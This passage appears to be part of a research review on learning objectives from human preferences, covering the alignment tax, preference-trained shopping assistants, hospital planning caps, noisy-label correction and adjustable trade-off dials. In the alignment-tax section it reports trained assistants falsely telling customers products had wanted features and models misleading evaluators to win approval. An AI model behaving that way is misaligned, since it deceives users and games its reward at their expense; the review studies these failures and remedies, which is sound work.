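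People sometimes chose an answer despite recognising its faults. In about 17% of votes, the overall winner did worse than its rival on at least one of the four qualities that voters rated separately (task performance, style, ease of interaction, and trust and ethics). In some of these votes, people may have deliberately accepted weaker performance in exchange for other qualities. Voters were slightly less keen to use such a winner again, giving it 4.27 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.52 when one model was better in almost every respect. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored well for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but finished in the lower half of the preference ranking.

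Prolific measured substance by having a language model score the conversations, not by checking their accuracy, so confident errors could have influenced both the model's scores and the voters' choices. Human labels are not a fixed standard either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

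### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the ability a model loses through alignment training. Researchers usually measure it by comparing test scores before and after training, and it is negative if the model improved.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured approval, usefulness and test scores together. They trained shopping assistants with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the judgements of simulated customers, played by a larger language model. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to rely on the assistant to find out which products had it. The value to the customer was:

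- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product with the feature, divided by the price paid

A customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $800 would therefore get 0.8.

When customers rated the assistant before they found out what they had bought, their satisfaction rose during training while the value they received fell. In the main experiment, that value ended below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. The training also imposed an alignment tax in the usual sense, lowering scores on tests unrelated to shopping, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model gives truthful answers.

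A second paper by many of the same researchers shows when the assistant's accuracy fell. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took the cheapest of three products and varied what the assistant knew about it:

| What the assistant knew | It said the product had the feature, before → after | Its claim matched what it knew, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
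| The feature was not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Preference training taught the assistant to give good news, and more than 80% of its responses then got the highest satisfaction rating. The three situations were equally common in the test, so overall accuracy fell from 71% to 44%. But accuracy improved when the good news was true. If 90% of the products had had the feature, with the rest split evenly between the other two situations, the same training would have raised overall accuracy by about 5 points. Whether preference training appears to reduce accuracy can therefore depend on the choice of test questions.

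The training seems to have changed what the assistant told customers much more than what it could work out. Its answers to multiple-choice questions about the same products suggested that its estimates of the facts were still fairly accurate, so a test that uses only such questions could miss most of the loss.

The effects were weaker outside the shopping task. According to the paper, statements that were literally true but misleading became 57.8% more common in shopping conversations, but only 7.9% more common across 100 other assistant roles and 4.1% more common on political questions. These small models learned one narrow task from simulated feedback, whereas companies such as OpenAI also reward correct answers. The results show one way preference training can reduce accuracy, but they do not estimate how much performance current commercial models lose to it.

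### What evaluators can check

A simple formula explains much of the difference between these results. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and b the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Training can raise approval by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more persuasive. Suppose half the answers are correct and evaluators approve 80% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. Ten more correct answers in every 100 would raise approval by only 1 percentage point, while making wrong answers as convincing as correct ones would raise it by 5. If evaluators approved only 10% of wrong answers, the ten extra correct answers would raise approval by 7 points, so training would reward accuracy much more strongly.

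Harder tasks and shorter deadlines should push b towards a. The evidence from Wen and colleagues is consistent with this, because evaluators who had ten minutes and could run tests made fewer errors than those who had three minutes to check a long passage. Those who could run tests were also less sure when the trained model fooled them. They usually reported 75% confidence in a faulty program, while more of the misled readers reported 100%. But the groups differed in tasks, tools and skills as well as time, and Wen and colleagues did not vary any of these separately. In Prolific's data, the share of contests decided by surface qualities rose from 6.6% towards 9% as models became more alike, which fits the same pattern because small differences in substance are harder to notice.

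There is less evidence on the effect of expertise. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with the GPT-4o update that ordinary users' ratings did not reveal, but their main concern was tone and style, and OpenAI did not report how many of them objected. A fair test would give the same answers to experts and non-experts and compare how often each group approves the wrong ones.

Giving people more time helps little if the reward model cannot learn what they found out. One of the reading rewards used by Wen and colleagues came from judgements made without a time limit, yet it raised evaluators' errors by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the Chatbot Arena votes. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original judges had other information to help them assess an argument, while the reward model was given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. It could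 learn which arguments the judges had found convincing but not how they had checked them.

Approval and performance rose together when the shopping customers found out what they had bought before giving a rating. Liang and colleagues simulated the purchase and told the customer whether the product had the feature. Satisfaction and the value received then both increased during training, as did scores on TruthfulQA and the other outside tests. The same approach worked for restaurant recommendations and course advice. In an online study with real people, assistants trained this way gave participants better results and left them more satisfied.

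The simulated outcomes did not have to be perfectly accurate for this to help. An assistant that falsely promised 8K resolution could raise a customer's hopes, but it could not change the simulation's description of the television. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the reward for exaggeration, even when another part of the same AI model predicts the outcome.

The corrected reading experiment had a similar advantage, since the reward model could compare an argument with the passage. The trained model also had the text it needed to find the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, because rewards cannot teach a model to report facts it has no way to find.

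Many chatbot answers are harder to check than a television's resolution. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, but will have rated the answer long before then.

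## How can the efficiency loss be bounded and the exchange rate checked?

A planner can bound the efficiency loss exactly by adding the limit as a constraint, because J is a known formula. Checking the exchange rate is harder because people must reveal how much efficiency they would give up, as well as which plan they prefer. Other remedies do neither, but they make the learned objective more accurate or its errors harder for an optimiser to exploit.

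### A cap on J

The solver first finds J*, the lowest possible J in the current context. It then solves

minimise f(u, x) over u, subject to g(u, x) ≤ 0 and J(u, x) ≤ (1 + ε)J*

where ε is the share of efficiency the planner is willing to lose. However badly f represents people's views, ΔJ cannot exceed εJ*. Waste cannot exceed it either, because waste is never larger than ΔJ.

In the earlier four-option example, J* is 100. The table shows what happens under different caps if the learned objective ranks the options correctly by R.

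| Cap | Options left | Choice | Largest possible ΔJ | Regret (weight 1 on R) | Regret (weight 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | A | A | 0 | 12 | 59 |
| 10% | A, B | B | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 25% | A, B, C | C | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | A, B, C, D | C | 30 | 9 | 0 |

A 10% cap excludes C and D, so the planner chooses B, losing 8 units of J and gaining 20 in acceptability. Under the cap, the planner could not lose more than 8 even if a faulty objective ranked D first. But for an evaluator who puts a weight of three on R, the cap rules out the best option.

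A cap doesn't protect acceptability. A fifth option with a J of 105 and an R of 60 would satisfy the 10% limit, and a bad learned objective could select it. The percentage also depends on what J includes. If every option included another 900 units of fixed staff costs, the four values would be 1,000, 1,008, 1,025 and 1,030, and a 10% cap would exclude none of them. The designer should therefore apply the percentage only to costs that the decision can change.

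In the hospital experiment, J is a weighted sum of patient numbers and site openings, so a cap would add one linear constraint and the same solvers could handle the problem. Masti and colleagues left the constraints unchanged, so their results do not show how much a cap would have reduced acceptability.

When ε is zero, preferences only break ties among nominal optima, as in the kidney exchange. This guarantees no loss in any single decision, but preferences have no effect if there is only one optimum. Exact ties are rare when J is a sum of distances measured to the metre, and a tolerance of 1% may give the planner many more plans to choose from.

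### A limit on unacceptability

The reverse arrangement optimises the stated objective and constrains the learned score. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained simulated robots this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. Each robot earned a known reward for its task while keeping a learned danger score below a limit.

To enforce a limit, the learned score must get the size of the costs right as well as the order of the runs. If the model ranks every run correctly but halves all the costs, a robot can do twice the permitted damage and still appear to comply. Li and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model tends to make this kind of error, because one collision often leads to others and a few runs become far more costly than the rest. A comparison records that such a run was worse, but not by how much.

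Their training data therefore include labels marking single runs as safe or unsafe. The standard rule sets the probability that a run is unsafe to σ(Ĉ), where σ is the logistic function, Ĉ is the learned cost and the cost limit is zero. When fitting unsafe runs, they use σ(Ĉ − δ) instead. If δ is 1 and an unsafe run has a learned cost of 0.5, its fitted probability of being unsafe is 38% instead of 62%, so training pushes its cost up further.

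| Task | Limit on true cost | Robot trained on true costs | Standard Bradley–Terry | With δ = 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The correction brought the average cost below the limit in all three tasks, but the robots earned less reward than under the standard model. In the pushing task, their reward fell from 4.09 to 3.20. Raising δ to 2 made the robots too cautious. The method also assumes that the labels contain no mistakes.

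A hospital planner can compute J exactly, so it has less reason to accept these difficulties. A limit on the learned score makes sense when some plans would be unacceptable no matter how much they saved, but evaluators would then have to judge whether individual plans are acceptable as well as compare pairs.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar plans

Caps leave the optimiser free to exploit errors among the plans that remain. One defence is to train several versions of the learned objective, with different random seeds or different subsets of the labels, and penalise plans on which they disagree:

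pessimistic score = average score + k × standard deviation of the scores

Lower scores are better, and k sets how heavily disagreement between the models counts against a plan. For example, five models might score plan A at 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21, and plan B at 5, 8, 10, 12 and 40. Plan B has the better average, 15 against 20. But with k at 1, its pessimistic score is 27.7 and plan A's is 20.6, so the planner chooses plan A.

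Models trained on comparisons have no common zero or scale, so their raw scores can't be compared. A simpler version counts votes instead. The hospital experiment trained seven networks in each setting, and a planner could keep the nominal plan unless at least six of the seven scored the new plan higher. If each network independently had a 30% chance of wrongly scoring the new plan higher, at least six would do so 0.4% of the time.

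Real networks are not independent, because they learn from the same kind of data. In the earlier example, where evaluators had judged only plans with u between 0 and 1, every straight-line model would wrongly predict high values at u = 5. Disagreement between models reveals some errors, but not those they share. Pessimism also rules out unfamiliar plans that are better.

A penalty for moving away from known plans does not rely on disagreement. In the same example, the true value was 4u − u² and the fitted line was about 3u. Above u = 1, the planner could maximise

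3u − λ(u − 1)²

which gives u = 1 + 3/(2λ). If λ is 15, the planner chooses 1.1, with a true value of about 3.2. At 1.5, it chooses the best plan, u = 2, with a value of 4. At 0.5, it chooses u = 4, which is worth nothing. The right λ depends on how quickly the model goes wrong outside the range people have judged, and the existing labels contain no information about that. In language models, where the usual penalty is KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors can defeat it altogether.

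### A few labels that are known to be right

If noise is the problem, a small set of carefully checked labels can help correct the rest. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) applies this idea to labels that mark a single response as good (1) or bad (0). It allows the error rate to vary between responses, because people seldom misjudge a response that ignores a clear instruction and often disagree about one that is kind but not very practical.

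Let μ be the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν the chance that a bad one gets a good label. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the ordinary training losses for the labels 1 and 0, the corrected losses are

corrected loss for a recorded 1 = [(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

corrected loss for a recorded 0 = [(1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose μ is 0.2, ν is 0.1, and the model rates a response highly, so that ℓ₁ is 0.2 and ℓ₀ is 1.7. The corrected losses are −0.23 and 1.91. If the response is good, the record will be 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in 20%, so the average corrected loss is 0.2, the same as the loss from a correct label.

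The error rates are unknown, so a second network estimates them for each response. It corrects for the expected errors using its current estimates, compares the result with the checked labels on similar responses, and adjusts the estimates until the two match as closely as possible.

Pan and colleagues added errors to three datasets and kept 5% of the original training labels as the checked set. They measured the results with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

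| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for every response | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each response accounted for much of the improvement. Pan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model against the corrected reward model, which improved its score on the safety test HarmBench from 0.665 without correction to 0.794. However, several rival methods had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM on each dataset.

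The correction is unbiased only if the estimated error rates are right, and it amplifies chance variation. Dividing by 1 − μ − ν multiplies the losses by up to 2.5 when both error rates are 30% and by up to 10 when both are 45%. A large dataset can average out the added variation, but 448 labels may be too few. Checking 5% of them would also give only 22 checked labels, which is very few for estimating how error rates vary between plans.

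The researchers generated the errors themselves and treated the original labels as correct. A hospital would have to produce its own checked labels, perhaps by asking several well-informed evaluators to discuss each plan. The method would also need adapting to pairwise comparisons, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work.

### Asking about the decisions that matter

Choosing more useful comparisons can help as much as collecting more labels. In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) used the three masses on springs again to test two ways of choosing which motions to compare. The simulated evaluator still ranked motions by speed first and used peak force to break ties, but both motions in a pair now started from the same position.

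Their pool-based method starts with a stock of unlabelled pairs and picks the one with the highest value of

(0.5 − |P − 0.5|) × D

P is the current model's probability that the first motion wins, so the first factor is largest when the model cannot predict the answer. D is the distance between the two motions plus the distance from this pair to the nearest labelled pair. Without the first distance, the method would favour nearly identical motions, because the model can never predict the answer for those.

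The other method, query synthesis, creates new pairs. It picks a starting position far from the earlier ones and runs the current learned controller and a randomly chosen earlier controller from there. The evaluator says which motion is better, and so judges behaviour that the learned objective produces.

Both methods began with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more. El Hasnaouy and colleagues used 200 new starting positions to compare the resulting controllers with one trained on 300 pairs.

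| Controller | Labelled pairs | Average settling time | Slowest run | Preferred to the 300-pair controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 300 | 8.86 steps | 17 steps | – |
| Pool-based | 40 | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
| Query synthesis | 40 | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 |

Both controllers trained on about an eighth of the labels did roughly as well as the controller trained on the full set, judged by the evaluator's rule. A controller trained on 40 pairs, half of them drawn at random from the pool, did worse in a smaller test. The query-synthesis controller was slower on average than the full-set controller, and in 61 of its 98 wins the two tied on settling time and it won by using less force.

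The count of 40 leaves out some of the questions a person would have had to answer. After each new label, El Hasnaouy and colleagues trained the model twice and kept the version whose slowest test run was faster. They note that a real evaluator would have to compare the two controllers. They also warn that query synthesis does not deliberately explore, so it can settle on a poor solution.

Their simulated evaluator never made a mistake, which favours both methods. A search for uncertain pairs will tend to find the close ones that people often misjudge. For a hospital, the most useful question may be whether people prefer the plan the solver would choose now to the nominal plan, because the sign of ΔR depends directly on the answer. Masti and colleagues never gave their network a label on a plan it had selected.

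### Asking how much

None of these methods fixes the exchange rate, which simple choices about acceptability leave open. Whitfill and Slocum, who asked labellers how much they would pay for the better of two answers, fit the learned score r by minimising

Σ (r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − amount)²

An improvement worth 10 then counts ten times as much as one worth 1. A test of whether this leads to better choices used pairs of language models that differed on only three questions, few enough for people to judge each model as a whole. Training on amounts selected a model the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on simple choices. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% for amounts and 33.3% for simple choices.

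In a fuller experiment, both methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without. When Whitfill and Slocum gave more weight to the comparisons that labellers valued most, the figures were 56.7% with amounts and 52.8% without. Training on amounts did worse on style differences, so it seems to have shifted effort from small improvements to large ones.

A planner can ask evaluators how much they would accept for a change, in units of J. In the four-option example, an evaluator with a weight of one would accept up to 20 more units of travel cost to move from A to B, which adds 8, but only up to 8 more to move from B to C, which adds 17.

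Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation, because some people name larger sums than others. This makes the labellers comparable but removes the unit, so the planner could no longer compare the result with J. A hospital would have to keep the original amounts and decide openly how to combine them when people differ. Evaluators may also be generous with a budget that isn't theirs.

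### Comparing only the successes

Evaluators who find amounts difficult can still reveal an exchange rate through ordinary choices, provided that the options differ in everything being traded. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, did this for AI agents that book car rides in Chinese. An agent can fail the task, or it can succeed while asking the passenger needless questions or making needless calls to the booking system. The score is

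success × 0.8838^(extra calls) × 0.7829^(extra messages)

Success is 1 or 0, so a failed booking scores zero however quick it was. "Extra" means more than a human assistant needed for the same task. A successful booking with three extra calls and two extra messages scores about 0.42.

Han and colleagues fitted the two penalties with a Bradley–Terry model on 320 human votes, each comparing two successful attempts at the same task. The penalty for an extra message was 2.01 times the penalty for an extra call, with a 90% interval from 1.40 to 2.96. This ratio is an exchange rate because the model predicts that votes would split evenly between an attempt with one extra message and an otherwise equal attempt with two extra calls. Brevity can never compensate for failure, because the votes compare only successful attempts.

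On new tasks, the score predicted 59 of the 75 votes that had a clear winner (78.7%). Weighting messages and calls equally predicted 58, and always putting messages first predicted 60, so these votes don't distinguish an exchange rate of two from a rate of one or from absolute priority for messages. A better check would include more pairs on which different rates predict different winners.

When two attempts differed only in calls, the score did no better than chance, and the votes split 11 to 11. Yet in a follow-up test, two annotators agreed on 78% of such pairs. They could see whether a call had checked something useful, which the number of calls does not capture. One annotator supplied most of the votes, so even the main result may reflect that person's taste.

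For a hospital, success could mean that every patient gets a suitable bed within a safe time. Evaluators would then compare only plans that meet this standard but differ in travel cost and in how evenly they fill the wards, and they would see the cost of each plan.

### Keeping predictions apart from preferences

If designers build an exchange rate into the training labels, they usually have to retrain the model to change it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* argues for training a model to predict facts and applying preferences only when someone makes a decision.

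In its basic case, a decision-maker has to act or not act on an uncertain event. If acting unnecessarily costs c_FP and failing to act when the event happens costs c_FN, the best rule is to act whenever the event's probability is at least

c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose opening a temporary ward that nobody needs counts as a loss of 1, and lacking one on a busy night counts as a loss of 4. The hospital should open the ward when the chance of a busy night is at least 20%. If the loss from a shortage rises to 9, the threshold falls to 10%, but the prediction model stays the same.

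The argument against building these costs into training has three steps:

1. More informative predictions never make a decision-maker worse off on average, because she can choose a different action for each prediction.
2. Under the paper's assumptions, a training objective that includes preferences gives the model less reason to learn fine distinctions, so its predictions move towards the average.
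3. No later adjustment can restore distinctions that the model never learned.

For instance, suppose half of all nights have a 10% chance of being busy and half a 40% chance. A hospital that can tell them apart opens the ward only on the riskier nights, at an average cost of 0.5. If training has merged the two groups into a single 25% prediction, the hospital always opens the ward and the average cost is 0.75.

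The second step can fail with a common way of building in preferences, which is to give each kind of error a weight during training. The paper shows that its condition holds for this method only if neither weight exceeds 1. With larger weights, training could produce more informative predictions instead. The main theorem also covers only events with two outcomes.

The paper makes an exception for people who cannot apply the decision rule well. Working out a threshold from a probability takes attention, and a tired nurse may do it badly. Building the preferences into the system can then lead to better decisions, even if the system learns less.

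Acceptability is itself a preference, so the theorem does not apply directly to the hospital allocation problem, but a similar separation is still possible. A planner could collect judgements of acceptability alone, compute J exactly and minimise J + w × (estimated R), whereas Masti and colleagues labelled plans by J + R. Administrators could then change w in an emergency without collecting new labels, provided the estimate of R measures the size of differences and not just their order.

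### When to offer a dial

An adjustable weight such as w lets each user choose a trade-off. For a planner that solves an optimisation problem, each new setting only requires another run of the solver. Users could also adjust a cap on J, and "up to 5% more travel" is easier to understand than a weight of 0.7.

Language models need more work, because each new setting usually requires training another model. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, looked for ways to predict whether a pair of objectives needs one. They measured how often the two objectives favour different responses (the conflict rate) and how strongly their scores correlate across an untuned model's answers.

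Both measures worked on HelpSteer, where people had scored the responses. Helpfulness and correctness conflicted in only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4% of pairs, and no weight improved both. A dial for setting the weight would therefore give users a real choice only between helpfulness and brevity.

The measures failed on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had scored. Conflict rates were 16% to 19% and correlations were high, but no model improved on both objectives. The trained models had become long-winded and repetitive. When Tsoi and Dönmez changed how the models generated text to try to reduce repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict may have come from how the models wrote or how the automatic scorer reacted to their writing.

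In the four-option example, J and R favour different options in four of the six pairs, a conflict rate of 67%. Without D, which B dominates, the rate is 100%, because any two plans on the efficient frontier conflict unless they tie on both J and R. A low conflict rate among ordinary plans therefore doesn't rule out a hard choice among the best ones, so planners should measure conflict among the plans they might adopt.

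Tsoi and Dönmez also tested ways to cover the settings between trained models with less compute. Blending the parameters of the two nearest models came closer overall to a model trained for the new setting than using the nearest one did, but neither method matched that model reliably. They trained each model only once and used automatic models for all the scoring.

Whoever controls the dial could also set it badly. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that a user could turn a control for balancing helpfulness against harmlessness towards less safe answers. A hospital could avoid a similar problem by fixing the dial's limits in advance and recording who changes the setting.

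### A measurement protocol

A fuller version of the hospital experiment, with real evaluators, could proceed as follows:

1. Choose about five contexts, from a quiet month to a full emergency, and collect training comparisons in each.
2. Train on a quarter, half and all of the comparisons. At each size, also train on copies with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped, so that the effects of scarce data and of noise can be told apart.
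3. Train at least 20 networks in each setting and record ΔJ for every network in every context, as a percentage of the nominal J.
4. Show the nominal and learned plans to people who supplied none of the training labels, without revealing which is which. Ask which plan they find more acceptable, leaving cost aside, and how much extra J the better plan would be worth. The average amount, counted as negative when they prefer the nominal plan, is ΔR in units of J.
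5. Look for waste by minimising J while keeping the learned score at least as good as the chosen plan's. If evaluators find the resulting plan at least as acceptable, the difference in J is waste.
6. Estimate regret by also solving the problem with caps of 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 25% on J, and asking the same evaluators what each plan is worth compared with the nominal one.

In the four-option example with a weight of one on R, subtracting ΔJ from these amounts leaves 12 for B and 3 for C, so C's regret is at least 9. With real evaluators, this method gives only a lower limit on regret, because an untried plan may be better.

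The confidence intervals have to allow for differences between people and between training runs. A hundred independent answers estimate the share of people who prefer a plan to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, so testing each learned plan in five contexts would take 500 answers. Evaluators could not judge every network's plans at that rate, but they could judge a random selection. Computing ΔJ needs no evaluators. The 95% interval for average ΔJ extends about 0.9 standard deviations either side of the estimate with seven networks, and about 0.5 with 20.

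The series of caps also tests for overoptimisation. If fresh evaluators like the plans more as the cap rises to 5% but less at 10%, the planner should keep the 5% cap until more labels are available.
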